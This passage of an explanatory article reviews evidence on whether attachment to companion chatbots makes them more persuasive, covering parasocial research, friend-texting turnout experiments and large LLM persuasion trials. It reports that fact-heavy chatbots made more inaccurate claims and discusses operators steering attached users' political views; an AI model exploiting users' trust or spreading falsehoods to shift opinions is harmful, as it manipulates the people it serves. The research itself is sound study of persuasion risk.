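# Does attachment to a companion chatbot make it more persuasive? The evidence and how to measure it

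## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

A companion chatbot is a chatbot built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some people talk to one for months, tell it things they tell nobody else, and come to feel that it knows them. Other people have changed their opinions after a single conversation with a chatbot they had no feelings for. Few researchers have directly tested whether attachment to a chatbot makes it more persuasive.

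Suppose a woman has confided in a chatbot persona called Mira since the spring. When she complains about traffic, Mira argues for a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the city centre, saying it would cut journey times and fund buses. Her neighbour reads an identical argument from a chatbot he has never used before. The next day both support the charge more than they did, but her support has increased more than his. Did her attachment to Mira cause the difference?

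The relationship isn't necessarily the cause. Mira may have been easier to persuade to begin with, since people who confide in chatbots differ from people who don't. Outside a thought experiment, she and her neighbour would also rarely receive the same words. After months of chats, the chatbot might focus on buses because Mira takes the bus, and the difference would then come from better-chosen content. Or she might have kept talking for an hour, while the neighbour closed the window after two minutes. The relationship itself makes the chatbot more persuasive only if comparable people who receive the same arguments change their views more with the relationship than without it. That extra change is relational amplification, and the main difficulty is isolating it.

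### The persona and the bond

The definition of a companion chatbot has to include general-purpose products, because users pay little attention to how companies market them. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) combines 30 interviews with a survey of 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, an app sold for companionship. Some people used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. *AI-RP* (Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann, 2026), a framework for how relationships with chatbots form, also includes general-purpose chatbots whenever people use them socially, even without intending to.

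A persona is the stable character that a chatbot presents, including its name, manner and apparent memories. Replika users pick an avatar, a name and a type of relationship, such as friend or romantic partner, and the app keeps a memory of conversations so the character seems continuous. The persona is distinct from the language model that generates its words, so a company can replace the model and keep the name, though users may well notice. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily restored it and began making the newer GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier".

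Attachment is a felt bond with a persona, shown by signs such as seeking it for comfort or being distressed at losing it. Plenty of people use chatbots for companionship with little attachment. In a survey of Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, 40% said a bit and 36% said not at all (Imagining the Digital Future Center, Elon University, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). So a study that compares users with non-users has not compared attached people with unattached ones. People can also become attached without being mistaken about what the chatbot is. Those studied by Manoli and colleagues formed deep attachments while denying that their chatbots had human qualities such as sentience.

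Two kinds of trust also need separating. Relational trust is confidence that a partner cares about you and means well, while trust in competence is confidence that it knows what it is talking about. You might trust a friend with your house keys but not trust their tax advice. In the Elon survey, 36% of companionship users agreed that AI cares about their well-being, and 46% put "complete" or "a lot of" trust in its information and advice. The questions had different answer options, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. A researcher who only asks "do you trust it?" cannot tell which kind of trust the answer reflects. In the congestion charge example, trust in competence would help Mira persuade the woman of the claim about journey times, and relational trust would help if she started to wonder whether somebody was using Mira to push an agenda.

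### What counts as a change of mind

An attitude is an evaluation, such as support for a congestion charge. A belief is what a person takes to be true, such as that the charge would shorten journeys. Someone may hold that belief and still oppose the charge as unfair to people on low wages. Beliefs of this kind can also be right or wrong, so researchers can measure whether a chatbot left people better or worse informed, as well as how much it changed their beliefs.

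The persuasion effect is the average difference in attitude or belief between people who received a persuasion attempt and comparable people who did not. The comparison group matters because opinions drift by themselves, and because groups start in different places. Suppose researchers measure support for the charge from 0 to 100 and find these (invented) averages:

| Chatbot | No argument | Argument for the charge | Persuasion effect |
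|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar persona | 54 | 62 | 8 points |
| Unfamiliar chatbot | 50 | 55 | 5 points |

Among people who heard the argument, the gap is 7 points (62 against 55), but 4 of those points were there without any argument, so the relationship added 3 points to the argument's effect.

Researchers often call points on a 0–100 scale percentage points, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) do in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a set of trials with British adults. The same phrase can also describe a change in a share of people, such as a rise in supporters from 50% to 55% of a population, which measures how many people support something rather than how strongly. An average change of 5 points on the scale could mean that everybody moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

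The other common unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation of support is 25 points, an effect of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. If people mostly agree and the standard deviation is only 10 points, the same effect is 0.5 standard deviations. This unit allows a rough comparison between a study with a 0–100 slider and one with a seven-point scale, but it makes an effect look larger when people's opinions are similar.

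### How a bond could change minds

The elaboration likelihood model, developed by the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, is the best-known account of why the same message persuades people in different ways. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message. People do more of it when they are motivated, for example because the charge affects their commute, and when they are able to, for example because they are rested and know the subject. When elaboration is high, persuasion depends largely on argument quality, which is how convincing the content is apart from who delivers it. When elaboration is low, people rely on cues such as whether they like the speaker. Most persuasion falls somewhere between these two extremes. Attitudes formed through careful thought tend to last longer and hold up better against counterarguments.

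In the model, the woman's bond with Mira could affect her response in several ways. Most obviously, it could serve as a cue, so that she agrees because she likes Mira while only half-attending to the message. Her trust could also change how closely she reads. She might read more carefully because Mira matters to her, or less carefully because she assumes Mira means well. If she is already thinking hard, her fondness might influence which thoughts come to mind.

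These possibilities lead to different predictions when researchers vary argument quality. If a bond acts as a cue, it should raise agreement with both strong and weak arguments. If it prompts closer reading, it should help strong arguments and hurt weak ones, so it could make a chatbot *less* persuasive when its case is bad. If it relaxes reading, it should shrink the difference between strong and weak arguments. A study that uses only strong arguments can show that a bond mattered, but not which of these happened. A standard and fair criticism of the model is that it allows so many roles that a researcher can fit it to almost any result afterwards. The model is useful when the researcher commits to a role in advance.

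All of this concerns acceptance, or how far a message moves a person who has encountered it. Exposure is whether the person encounters the message, and how much of it. A bond could raise either one. Suppose everyone who reads the case for the charge moves by 5 points, attached or not, but 60% of attached users stay in the conversation long enough to read it and only 20% of the others do. The average effect is then 3 points among attached users and 1 point among the rest, even though the message is equally persuasive to readers in both groups. An experiment that makes everybody read the message would find no amplification, but someone trying to shift opinion across a whole app would still move attached users three times as much on average as the others. Opportunities for this already exist, since 11% of companionship users in the Elon survey had used AI to explore who or what to vote for.

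A moderator is a variable that changes the size of an effect. If the argument for the charge moves lonely people by 8 points and everyone else by 4, loneliness is a moderator. A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Suppose a company makes a chatbot more relationship-seeking, so that it invites a bond through self-disclosure, simulated emotion and signs of personal investment. If users become attached, attachment raises relational trust, and trust makes them readier to accept the argument, then attachment and trust are mediators. Attachment is a moderator when researchers ask whether attached users respond more strongly to a given argument, and a mediator when they ask how the redesign changed users' minds.

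### The dispute over "parasocial"

Many researchers call bonds like the one with Mira parasocial. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to explain how audiences could feel they intimately knew people on screen. They called these encounters "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". For example, a newsreader cannot answer a viewer who talks to the screen. Kirk and colleagues also apply the term to chatbots, and Cambridge Dictionary, which made "parasocial" its word of the year for 2025, includes artificial intelligence in its definition alongside celebrities and fictional characters.

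*Ghosting the Machine* (Banks, 2026) argues that it is an error to call relationships with chatbots parasocial. Each turn of the conversation depends on the one before, the user and the chatbot both shape it, and many chatbots adapt to their users over time, so Horton and Wohl's criteria are not met. Banks takes reciprocity to mean an exchange in which each side's moves depend on the other's, which requires neither intention nor humanity. Banks answers the objection that users merely project feelings onto a machine by arguing that people do the same with their dogs, and nobody calls that parasocial. Rupprechter and colleagues make the same complaint about interactivity. They add that researchers often conflate parasocial *interaction*, which is a single encounter, with a parasocial *relationship*, which outlasts it.

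Banks is right about the structure of the exchange, and this matters for persuasion. Unlike a television character, a chatbot can respond at any length to a person's doubts about the congestion charge, so findings about media figures may not carry over to it. Banks's definition of reciprocity is less convincing. Banks admits that it is minimalist, and it seems broad enough to include an automated phone menu. People who say that a chatbot cannot return affection usually mean that nothing is at stake for it. Turn-taking does not settle whether they are right, and neither does Banks's other argument, that it is difficult to know any other mind.

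A workable definition of a parasocial relationship is a lasting bond with a media figure or artificial persona that cannot return it as a person would. This definition avoids most of the dispute and allows for a partner that answers, though Banks would presumably still reject the label. Because the bond must be lasting, ten pleasant minutes with a warm chatbot count only as an interaction, and an experiment that stops there has not tested a relationship.

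### How common companionship use is, and who controls the persona

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship depend heavily on what the survey asks. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of US adults ever use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, the second figure is one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The Elon researchers found 27% among adult internet users, but they counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement.

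When Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 adults in Britain, 33% said that over the previous year they had turned to AI for emotional support, company or someone to talk to. Only 8% did this every week, and 4% every day. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. Romantic use is rarer, though the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* reports that 10% to 15% of young adults with a real-life partner also interact regularly with an AI romantic companion. Strong bonds seem most likely among frequent users, who are probably a few percent of adults. In a country the size of the United States, that is still millions of people.

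The persona a user is attached to belongs to the operator, the company that runs the chatbot, and the operator can sell it. A human friend who takes up a cause has usually come to believe in it, but an operator can change a persona's position for all users at once without changing its name, manner or memories.

Character.AI, a service where people talk to a wide range of characters, went through such a sale in its 2026 bankruptcy. The Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models, at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal includes 21 million user accounts. User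 information moves with the platform to an owner the users did not choose, so that people keep their characters and chat histories, but no accounts or data of under-18s transfer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported in November, when the price was lower, that the deal depended on transferring chats without asking users again. The buyer says it will maintain the platform's safety and privacy standards, and nothing in the announcement suggests a plan to use the platform for persuasion. The sale still needs the approval of the bankruptcy court in Delaware, which has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, 2026.

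## What research on friends, media figures and early relational software predicts

Long before companion chatbots existed, researchers studied whether people are more easily persuaded by friends, by celebrities they feel close to and by software with a friendly manner. Surveys usually link close bonds with persuasion. But in two experiments, researchers improved the relationship while keeping the message the same. In both, people liked the persuader more but didn't change their views or habits any more than the comparison group did.

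### Bonds with media figures

Horton and Wohl's 1956 description of parasocial bonds included *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme in which an unnamed woman spoke to each listener as though he were her lover. They relied on observing radio and television personalities, as AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* points out, and ran no experiment. Their essay helps explain why a listener might trust her, but it can't show whether that trust changed his opinions.

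Other researchers were already testing how a message's source affects persuasion. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to sources the students either trusted or distrusted. The trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Researchers usually define credibility as expertise plus trustworthiness. It is separate from liking, since a patient can find a doctor credible without liking them.

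Drawing on the elaboration likelihood model, Bickmore and Picard write in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005) that being liked helps a persuader little or not at all when the decision is personally important to the listener. So being liked should help Mira more when she argues for a congestion charge to someone who rarely drives than to someone who would pay it every morning.

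The communication researcher Emily Moyer-Gusé proposed in 2008 that a bond can also weaken people's resistance to a message. She was writing about television dramas made to promote health or social causes. Viewers resist such messages partly by counterarguing, or thinking of objections. They may also feel reactance, the irritation people feel when somebody seems to be limiting their freedom to decide, which can push them towards the opposite view. In her account, a viewer who feels close to a character treats the character rather like a friend, so the character's advice feels less like an order and provokes less reactance. The viewer is also less inclined to object, because they like the character and because finding fault would interrupt a story they are enjoying.

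Only part of this applies to chatbots. A driver who resents a government advert might well take the same point more calmly from Mira. But when Mira argues for a policy, there is no story to absorb the driver, so the bond has to reduce counterarguing without that help.

*Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* (Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier, 2020), the main quantitative summary of this research, pooled 120 studies from four decades. Parasocial relationships correlated strongly with persuasive outcomes, but lasting relationships and single parasocial interactions did not differ in their effects on those outcomes. If that holds for chatbots, months with Mira might add little to the persuasive effect of one engaging conversation.

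The correlation could also arise because people bond with media figures they already agree with. One survey found that people with stronger parasocial relationships with Donald Trump were more likely to have voted for him in 2016 and to support his policies, but their support could easily have come first. Puspasari and Madison surveyed more than 400 online workers and found instead that people who had more parasocial interaction with Trump had *more negative* attitudes towards him, perhaps because some of them were mentally arguing with him. A questionnaire that mixes engagement with a persona and fondness for it could therefore produce a correlation in either direction.

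Most of the research cannot show whether attachment or persuasion came first. *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* (Schramm, Liebers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 281 studies published from 2016 to 2020, nearly all of which measured people at a single point in time. About 59% used surveys and 25% used experiments, compared with 64% and 17% over the previous six decades. The most popular questionnaire, used in 86 of the studies, is presented as a measure of parasocial interaction, but most of its questions are about relationships.

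Even the experiments often don't randomise the bond. A researcher can randomly decide which viewers see a notice saying that a video is sponsored, but the viewers already have feelings about the person in it. If devoted fans then respond differently from casual viewers, the cause might be their devotion, their age or how well they know the product.

### Influencers

Social media influencers resemble companion personas more closely than television characters do, because they sometimes reply and because companies pay to use their bond with followers. Schramm and colleagues describe dozens of studies on whether followers with strong parasocial relationships respond better to influencers' advertising. A recommendation usually works best when the influencer suits the product, as when an athlete promotes running shoes. But followers with a long-standing bond can overlook a poor match and accept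 the product uncritically. Early findings suggest this happens most when the intention to sell isn't obvious.

Followers who know more about advertising tactics spot them quickly and are less susceptible to them. But recognising an advert doesn't always protect people. In one study, children with strong bonds to an influencer still responded to the promotion even when a notice disclosed that it was advertising.

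These findings support amplification more directly than the Trump surveys do, because they concern particular messages. Even so, fondness may not be the main cause. *Meta-analysis of social media influencer impact* (Han, 2023) draws on theories of source credibility as well as parasocial interaction. Followers may treat influencers partly as product experts, and a user's trust in Mira's competence might likewise matter more than their affection for her. Influencer research also deals largely with purchases, many of them small, where liking should have the most influence. A political opinion held for twenty years should be harder to change.

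### Friends who text about voting

Researchers can randomise whether a friend sends a message, though not who is friends with whom. *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (Schein, Vafa and colleagues, 2021) analyses an experiment of this kind from the 2018 US midterm elections. The experiment used Outvote, an app for texting contacts to encourage them to vote. Each user queued contacts to text, and in queues of five or more the app silently skipped each person with 5% probability.

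The people the app skipped served as a control group, but skipping didn't fully determine who got a text. Many users gave up partway through a long queue, so only 29% of the people the app did not skip received one. Of the skipped people, 13% got one anyway because somebody queued them again. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would get a text only if the app didn't skip them. Among these people, a friend's text raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 15.3).

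That is a very large effect for a text message. Impersonal mass texts and emails typically raise turnout by less than one percentage point. The friends' messages seem to have worked much better, and better writing can't be the reason, because about 98% of them were the app's default text or a minor variant, such as the default with an emoticon added.

Schein, Blei and Green ran a second experiment with the same app during the 2020 presidential election. This time they shuffled the order of each queue, so that people near the end were less likely to be reached before the user gave up. They estimated a smaller effect of 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 6.7, and suggest that record turnout left friends with fewer people to mobilise. If both experiments measured the same effect, an average weighted by their precision would be about 4 points, with an interval from just above zero to nearly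 8. In *The impact of a relational contact*, a meta-analysis completed before the second experiment, Zucker (2020) preferred an estimate of 2.8 points.

A friend's text probably raises turnout more than a mass text does, but no one in either experiment received the same message from a stranger. The mass-texting results come from different people in different elections, and Outvote's users chose which friends to contact.

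A reminder to vote also contains very little argument. Most people who receive one presumably already think voting is worthwhile, so the friend doesn't have to change their attitude. The friend may just get them to read the message, which is an effect on exposure, or make it embarrassing not to vote. *Turnout Nation* (Green and McClellan, 2020) tested a campaign that relied much more on personal ties. It recruited "captains", each responsible for getting particular friends and relatives to the polls, and organisers supervised them. That smaller experiment, in the 2019 municipal elections, also found large effects. But captains can ask on election night whether their friends and relatives voted, and will keep seeing them in person afterwards. A chatbot could ask the same question, but it is easier to lie to and the user won't have to face it at social or family gatherings.

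### Better listening without more persuasion

A cleaner test varies the quality of a relationship and the presence of an argument separately. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Listen for a change?*, with a relationship lasting about ten minutes. Professional canvassers talked by video with 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorised immigration. The study randomised whether canvassers told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether they practised high-quality listening, which The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025) describes as asking open-ended questions, avoiding judgement and showing engagement.

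This produced four groups: story and listening, story alone, listening alone, and neither. The researchers could therefore subtract the story's effect without good listening from its effect with good listening, which is the same subtraction that defines relational amplification. Earlier canvassing experiments had durably reduced prejudice by combining stories with non-judgemental listening, but they could not show how much of the reduction came from the listening.

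The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and the change was still there five weeks later. Listening did not make the story more persuasive, although it improved people's view of the canvasser, made them think more about the issue and, according to The Varsity, reduced their defensiveness.

This is the strongest evidence in the older literature against amplification. Researchers had expected listening to help persuasion because it would improve views of the persuader, increase thinking and lower defensiveness. It did all three, but persuasion stayed the same. Perhaps these effects matter less than researchers assumed. Or they may help persuasion while listening also hurts it, because people who are invited to explain their opinion rehearse their reasons for holding it. Companion chatbots that constantly ask users what they think might strengthen their existing views in the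 same way.

The experiment shows that being more likeable isn't enough to make someone more persuasive, but it doesn't show what happens when people are attached to the persuader. Participants spent only ten minutes with a courteous stranger. They had no history with the canvasser that would give them grounds for trust, and nothing to lose if they disappointed the canvasser.

### Laura, the exercise adviser

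Bickmore and Picard came closer to that situation, though with much simpler technology than today's. They built Laura, an animated exercise adviser that followed a script and spoke with a synthesised voice. Users picked their replies from menus. They asked 101 people to use Laura on their home computers for about ten minutes every day for a month.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. In the first, a "relational" Laura made small talk, joked, sympathised, referred back to earlier conversations and addressed the user as a friend. In the second, Laura covered the same exercise material in a businesslike way, with almost none of these behaviours. The third group got progress charts and educational pages but no Laura. Comparing the first two groups comes close to isolating the effect of the relationship, but it doesn't separate the effects of the jokes, the sympathy and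 the memory.

Bickmore and Picard measured the relationship with a questionnaire adapted from psychotherapy, where it assesses the "working alliance" between therapist and client. It asks about their bond, meaning mutual liking and trust, and whether they agree on the tasks and goals of the treatment. Near the end of the month, the relational Laura scored higher on the bond than the businesslike version (4.64 against 4.33 out of 7), but not significantly higher on tasks or goals. People also liked her more. At the final session, users could leave with a plain "Bye" or tell Laura they would miss her. In the relational group, 69% chose the sentimental farewell, compared with 35% in the businesslike group. Three people in the relational group pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running, and nobody in the businesslike group did.

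None of this made them exercise more. All three groups became more active during the month, and activity fell again in the two weeks afterwards. In the last nine days, people with the relational Laura averaged 9,523 steps a day and people with the businesslike Laura averaged 10,435, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the least active participants, those with either Laura were more active in the final week than those without her. Daily conversations with an adviser therefore seem to have helped the least active people, whether or not the adviser acted like a friend.

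Bickmore and Picard suggest that a stronger bond may not be enough without more agreement on tasks and goals, that the study may have been too small, and that a month may be too short. Many users also found the scripts repetitive, and a few said this made them less motivated. The small sample is a serious problem because, with about 30 people in each Laura group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference in walking only if it was at least roughly 0.6 standard deviations, or over 2,000 steps a day. The groups' bond with Laura differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so the effect on walking would have had to be larger than the difference in bond to be reliably detected.

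Exercise is also a hard test for persuasion. The participants already wanted to be more active, and people can be convinced that they should walk more and still not do it. Bickmore and Picard recorded steps and minutes of activity rather than attitudes, so Laura might have changed people's opinions without changing how much they walked. They also warned that trusted agents could give marketers "more potent means of persuasion" than ordinary advertising, which is plausible, but their experiment gives no evidence for it.

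The experiments with the canvassers and with Laura should lower expectations that attachment amplifies persuasion, and especially that a warmer manner automatically makes a persuader more effective. They provide much less evidence about deep attachment, because Laura's users rated their bond with her a little above the middle of the scale, whereas some companion-app users would grieve if their persona disappeared.

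### What different effects of a bond would look like in the data

If Mira's user and her neighbour respond differently to the same argument for a congestion charge, the user's bond with Mira could explain the difference in several ways, each of which would produce different evidence.

| Possible effect of the bond | What attached users should do, compared with unattached users |
|---|---|
| Less counterarguing | Think of fewer objections. The extra persuasion should be largest among people who would otherwise object most, and for weak arguments |
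| More attention | Remember more of the message. Strong arguments should persuade them more and weak ones less |
| More charitable reading | Think about the message just as much, but more favourably. Vague claims should gain most |
| Suspicion | Change their minds less, or move the other way, once they notice that the persona is trying to persuade them |
| Damage to the bond | Trust the persona less and use it less afterwards, so that later attempts work less well |

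Moyer-Gusé predicts reduced counterarguing. Researchers can test this by asking people to write down the thoughts they had while reading, then counting the objections. They might easily mistake charitable reading for reduced counterarguing, since both raise agreement, but a charitable reader is still thinking hard. If Mira says that a charge "would help the city", a fond user may take this to mean cleaner air and faster buses, while a stranger would ask for figures. Fondness should help much less when the claim is precise and easy to check.

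Some of the evidence that a close bond can make people more attentive and more critical listeners comes from research in schools. Bickmore and Picard cite findings that friends who worked together were both more supportive and more critical of each other than non-friends were. In at least one experiment, friends also worked longer on the task and remembered more of it.

Suspicion depends on persuasion knowledge, which is what people know about persuasion tactics and how to respond to them. *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to organise a meta-analysis of 1,531 effect sizes from 251 papers. Followers expect influencers to sell things, but Mira's user expects comfort, so she might never notice a sales pitch. If she did, she might wonder whether months of sympathy had been preparation for it. Researchers could test this by telling a random half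 of users that a sponsor had paid for the argument. If suspicion matters, the announcement should reduce Mira's persuasiveness more than an unfamiliar chatbot's.

Several of these effects can occur together and cancel out. Suppose half of attached users object less and move 3 points further than they otherwise would, while the other half become suspicious and move 3 points less. The average would show no amplification, even though the bond changed every attached user's response. A null result like the one in the listening experiment might come from this kind of cancellation, which is a reason to record people's thoughts and suspicions as well as their final opinions.

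Damage to the bond would take longer to appear. In a loose parallel from television research, the viewers with the strongest bonds to a star felt the break most intensely when a scandal about the star became public. The turnout experiments recorded who voted, but not what people thought of the friends who had texted them. For a companion chatbot, researchers would need to measure trust and continued use for weeks after the persuasion attempt. They would also need to follow the people who quit, because users who felt betrayed would be among the first to leave.

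## How persuasive chatbots are when there is no relationship

In experiments, a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot can move people's views on a policy by around 10 points on a 0–100 scale. If Mira's user moved that far on the congestion charge, her bond with Mira might have contributed nothing. Most of the persuasion in these experiments seems to come from the amount of information the chatbots provide.

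### What makes a chatbot's conversation persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average, and then rated the statement again. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The conversations shifted agreement toward the model's position by an average of 9.4 points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

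Some participants read a 200-word message written by the model instead of talking to it. A message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.6 points. So it helps if people can ask questions and raise doubts, at least at first. A month later, Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 3.2 points for the GPT-4o conversation and 3.0 for the message. The advantage of conversation had almost disappeared, although the estimate for the message is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction even straight away, in smaller experiments on controversial American issues. Any extra persuasion from a bond could fade in the same way, so a study that measures attitudes only minutes after the chat may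 overstate it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The plainest, "Be as persuasive as you can", produced an effect of 8.3 points. Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, the largest effect of the eight. Storytelling was less persuasive than giving information. Deep canvassing, which combines stories with non-judgemental listening, did significantly worse than the plain instruction.

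This seems to count against the idea that a chatbot persuades people by seeming to care about them. But the researchers note that these strategies may work less well when an AI uses them, for example if people see AI as less empathic. Mira's user may well find Mira empathic, so results from people who have no relationship with the chatbot could underestimate how well listening and stories would work on that user.

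To see why information worked so well, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions. They randomised the instructions and the models but not the number of claims, so the count may partly reflect something else, such as how thorough the answers were. The claims also didn't have to be true. When one version of GPT-4o switched to the information strategy, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%.

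Personalisation made little difference. The researchers gave models the participant's starting attitude and written reasons for it, and in some versions nine demographic and political details as well. Pooled across methods, this made the models 0.4 points more persuasive. If personal information generally helps as little as it did here, a detail such as the user taking the bus would make Mira little more persuasive. But users reveal much more over months of confiding in a chatbot than they do in a questionnaire, including which arguments they have already rejected.

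The choice of model mattered far more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. A study comparing a companion app with a general-purpose chatbot that runs on a different model could easily find a gap of that size even if attachment had no effect.

### Chatbots against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with people who are good at persuasion. In four experiments, 6,923 people had typed conversations with a human or an AI, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The first three experiments measured attitudes to UK policies:

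| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | How much further the AI moved people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters were skilled and well prepared. They included four world champions, they chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. In the coaching sessions, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

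The AI wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers also tested a version of the AI restricted to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI, but people stayed in the conversation for just as many turns. A chatbot's patience and politeness therefore seem to give it little advantage over good debaters when it has to match their speed and message length.

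The restriction also changed how people felt about the chatbot. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. They also felt less understood (by 7 points) and enjoyed the conversation less (by 6 points), even though nobody had told the chatbot to be colder. If a researcher saw only that people who felt understood had changed their minds more, they might mistake an effect of the information for an effect of the relationship.

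In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This result is consistent with the randomised listening experiment by Santoro and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence because the persuaders chose their own approach.

At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

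An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), by contrast found practically no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and several of them tested single messages from GPT-3, a much weaker model than current ones. Results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain. The average is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a current chatbot can be when instructed to use plenty of facts. In any case, Mira should be compared with an unfamiliar chatbot rather than a human debater.

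### Candidates, adverts and petitions

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to change than opinions about most policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with an AI that supported one of the two main candidates in a national election. More than 2,300 Americans had conversations of about six minutes before the 2024 election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports shifts of roughly 2 to 4 points among people whose chatbot supported the other side, and weaker effects a month later. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, according to Scientific American. The AI became substantially less persuasive when the researchers told it not to use factual claims, according to Argyle (2025) in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*.

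These shifts are bigger than campaign adverts usually produce, but chatbots were no more persuasive than a video or adverts when researchers compared them directly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, a chatbot argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The researchers instructed it to listen actively, show compassion and build rapport through vulnerability. It shifted people's views by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.35 for a three-minute video of a teacher. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. In the second experiment, real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds did at least as well as a chatbot across three issues.

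Chen and colleagues also estimated that, including the cost of getting people to see or hear the argument, persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. But they concluded that traditional methods are currently much easier to use on a large scale. It is hard to get millions of voters to open a conversation with a political chatbot. The operator of a companion app has less of this problem because its users open the app anyway, though some might leave if the persona started talking about politics.

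Most of this research measures opinions, but changes in opinion turn out to be a poor predictor of action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second.

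With so few conditions, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. But their other results support the same conclusion. The instruction to give information about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

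In their comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the option of donating some of it to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21p, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

A bond could therefore change what people do without changing what they think. The friends who texted through Outvote may have raised turnout this way. If Mira's user already supports the congestion charge, Mira only has to get her to respond to the public consultation. A study that measured only her support for the charge would record no effect.

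### Arguing back less without a bond

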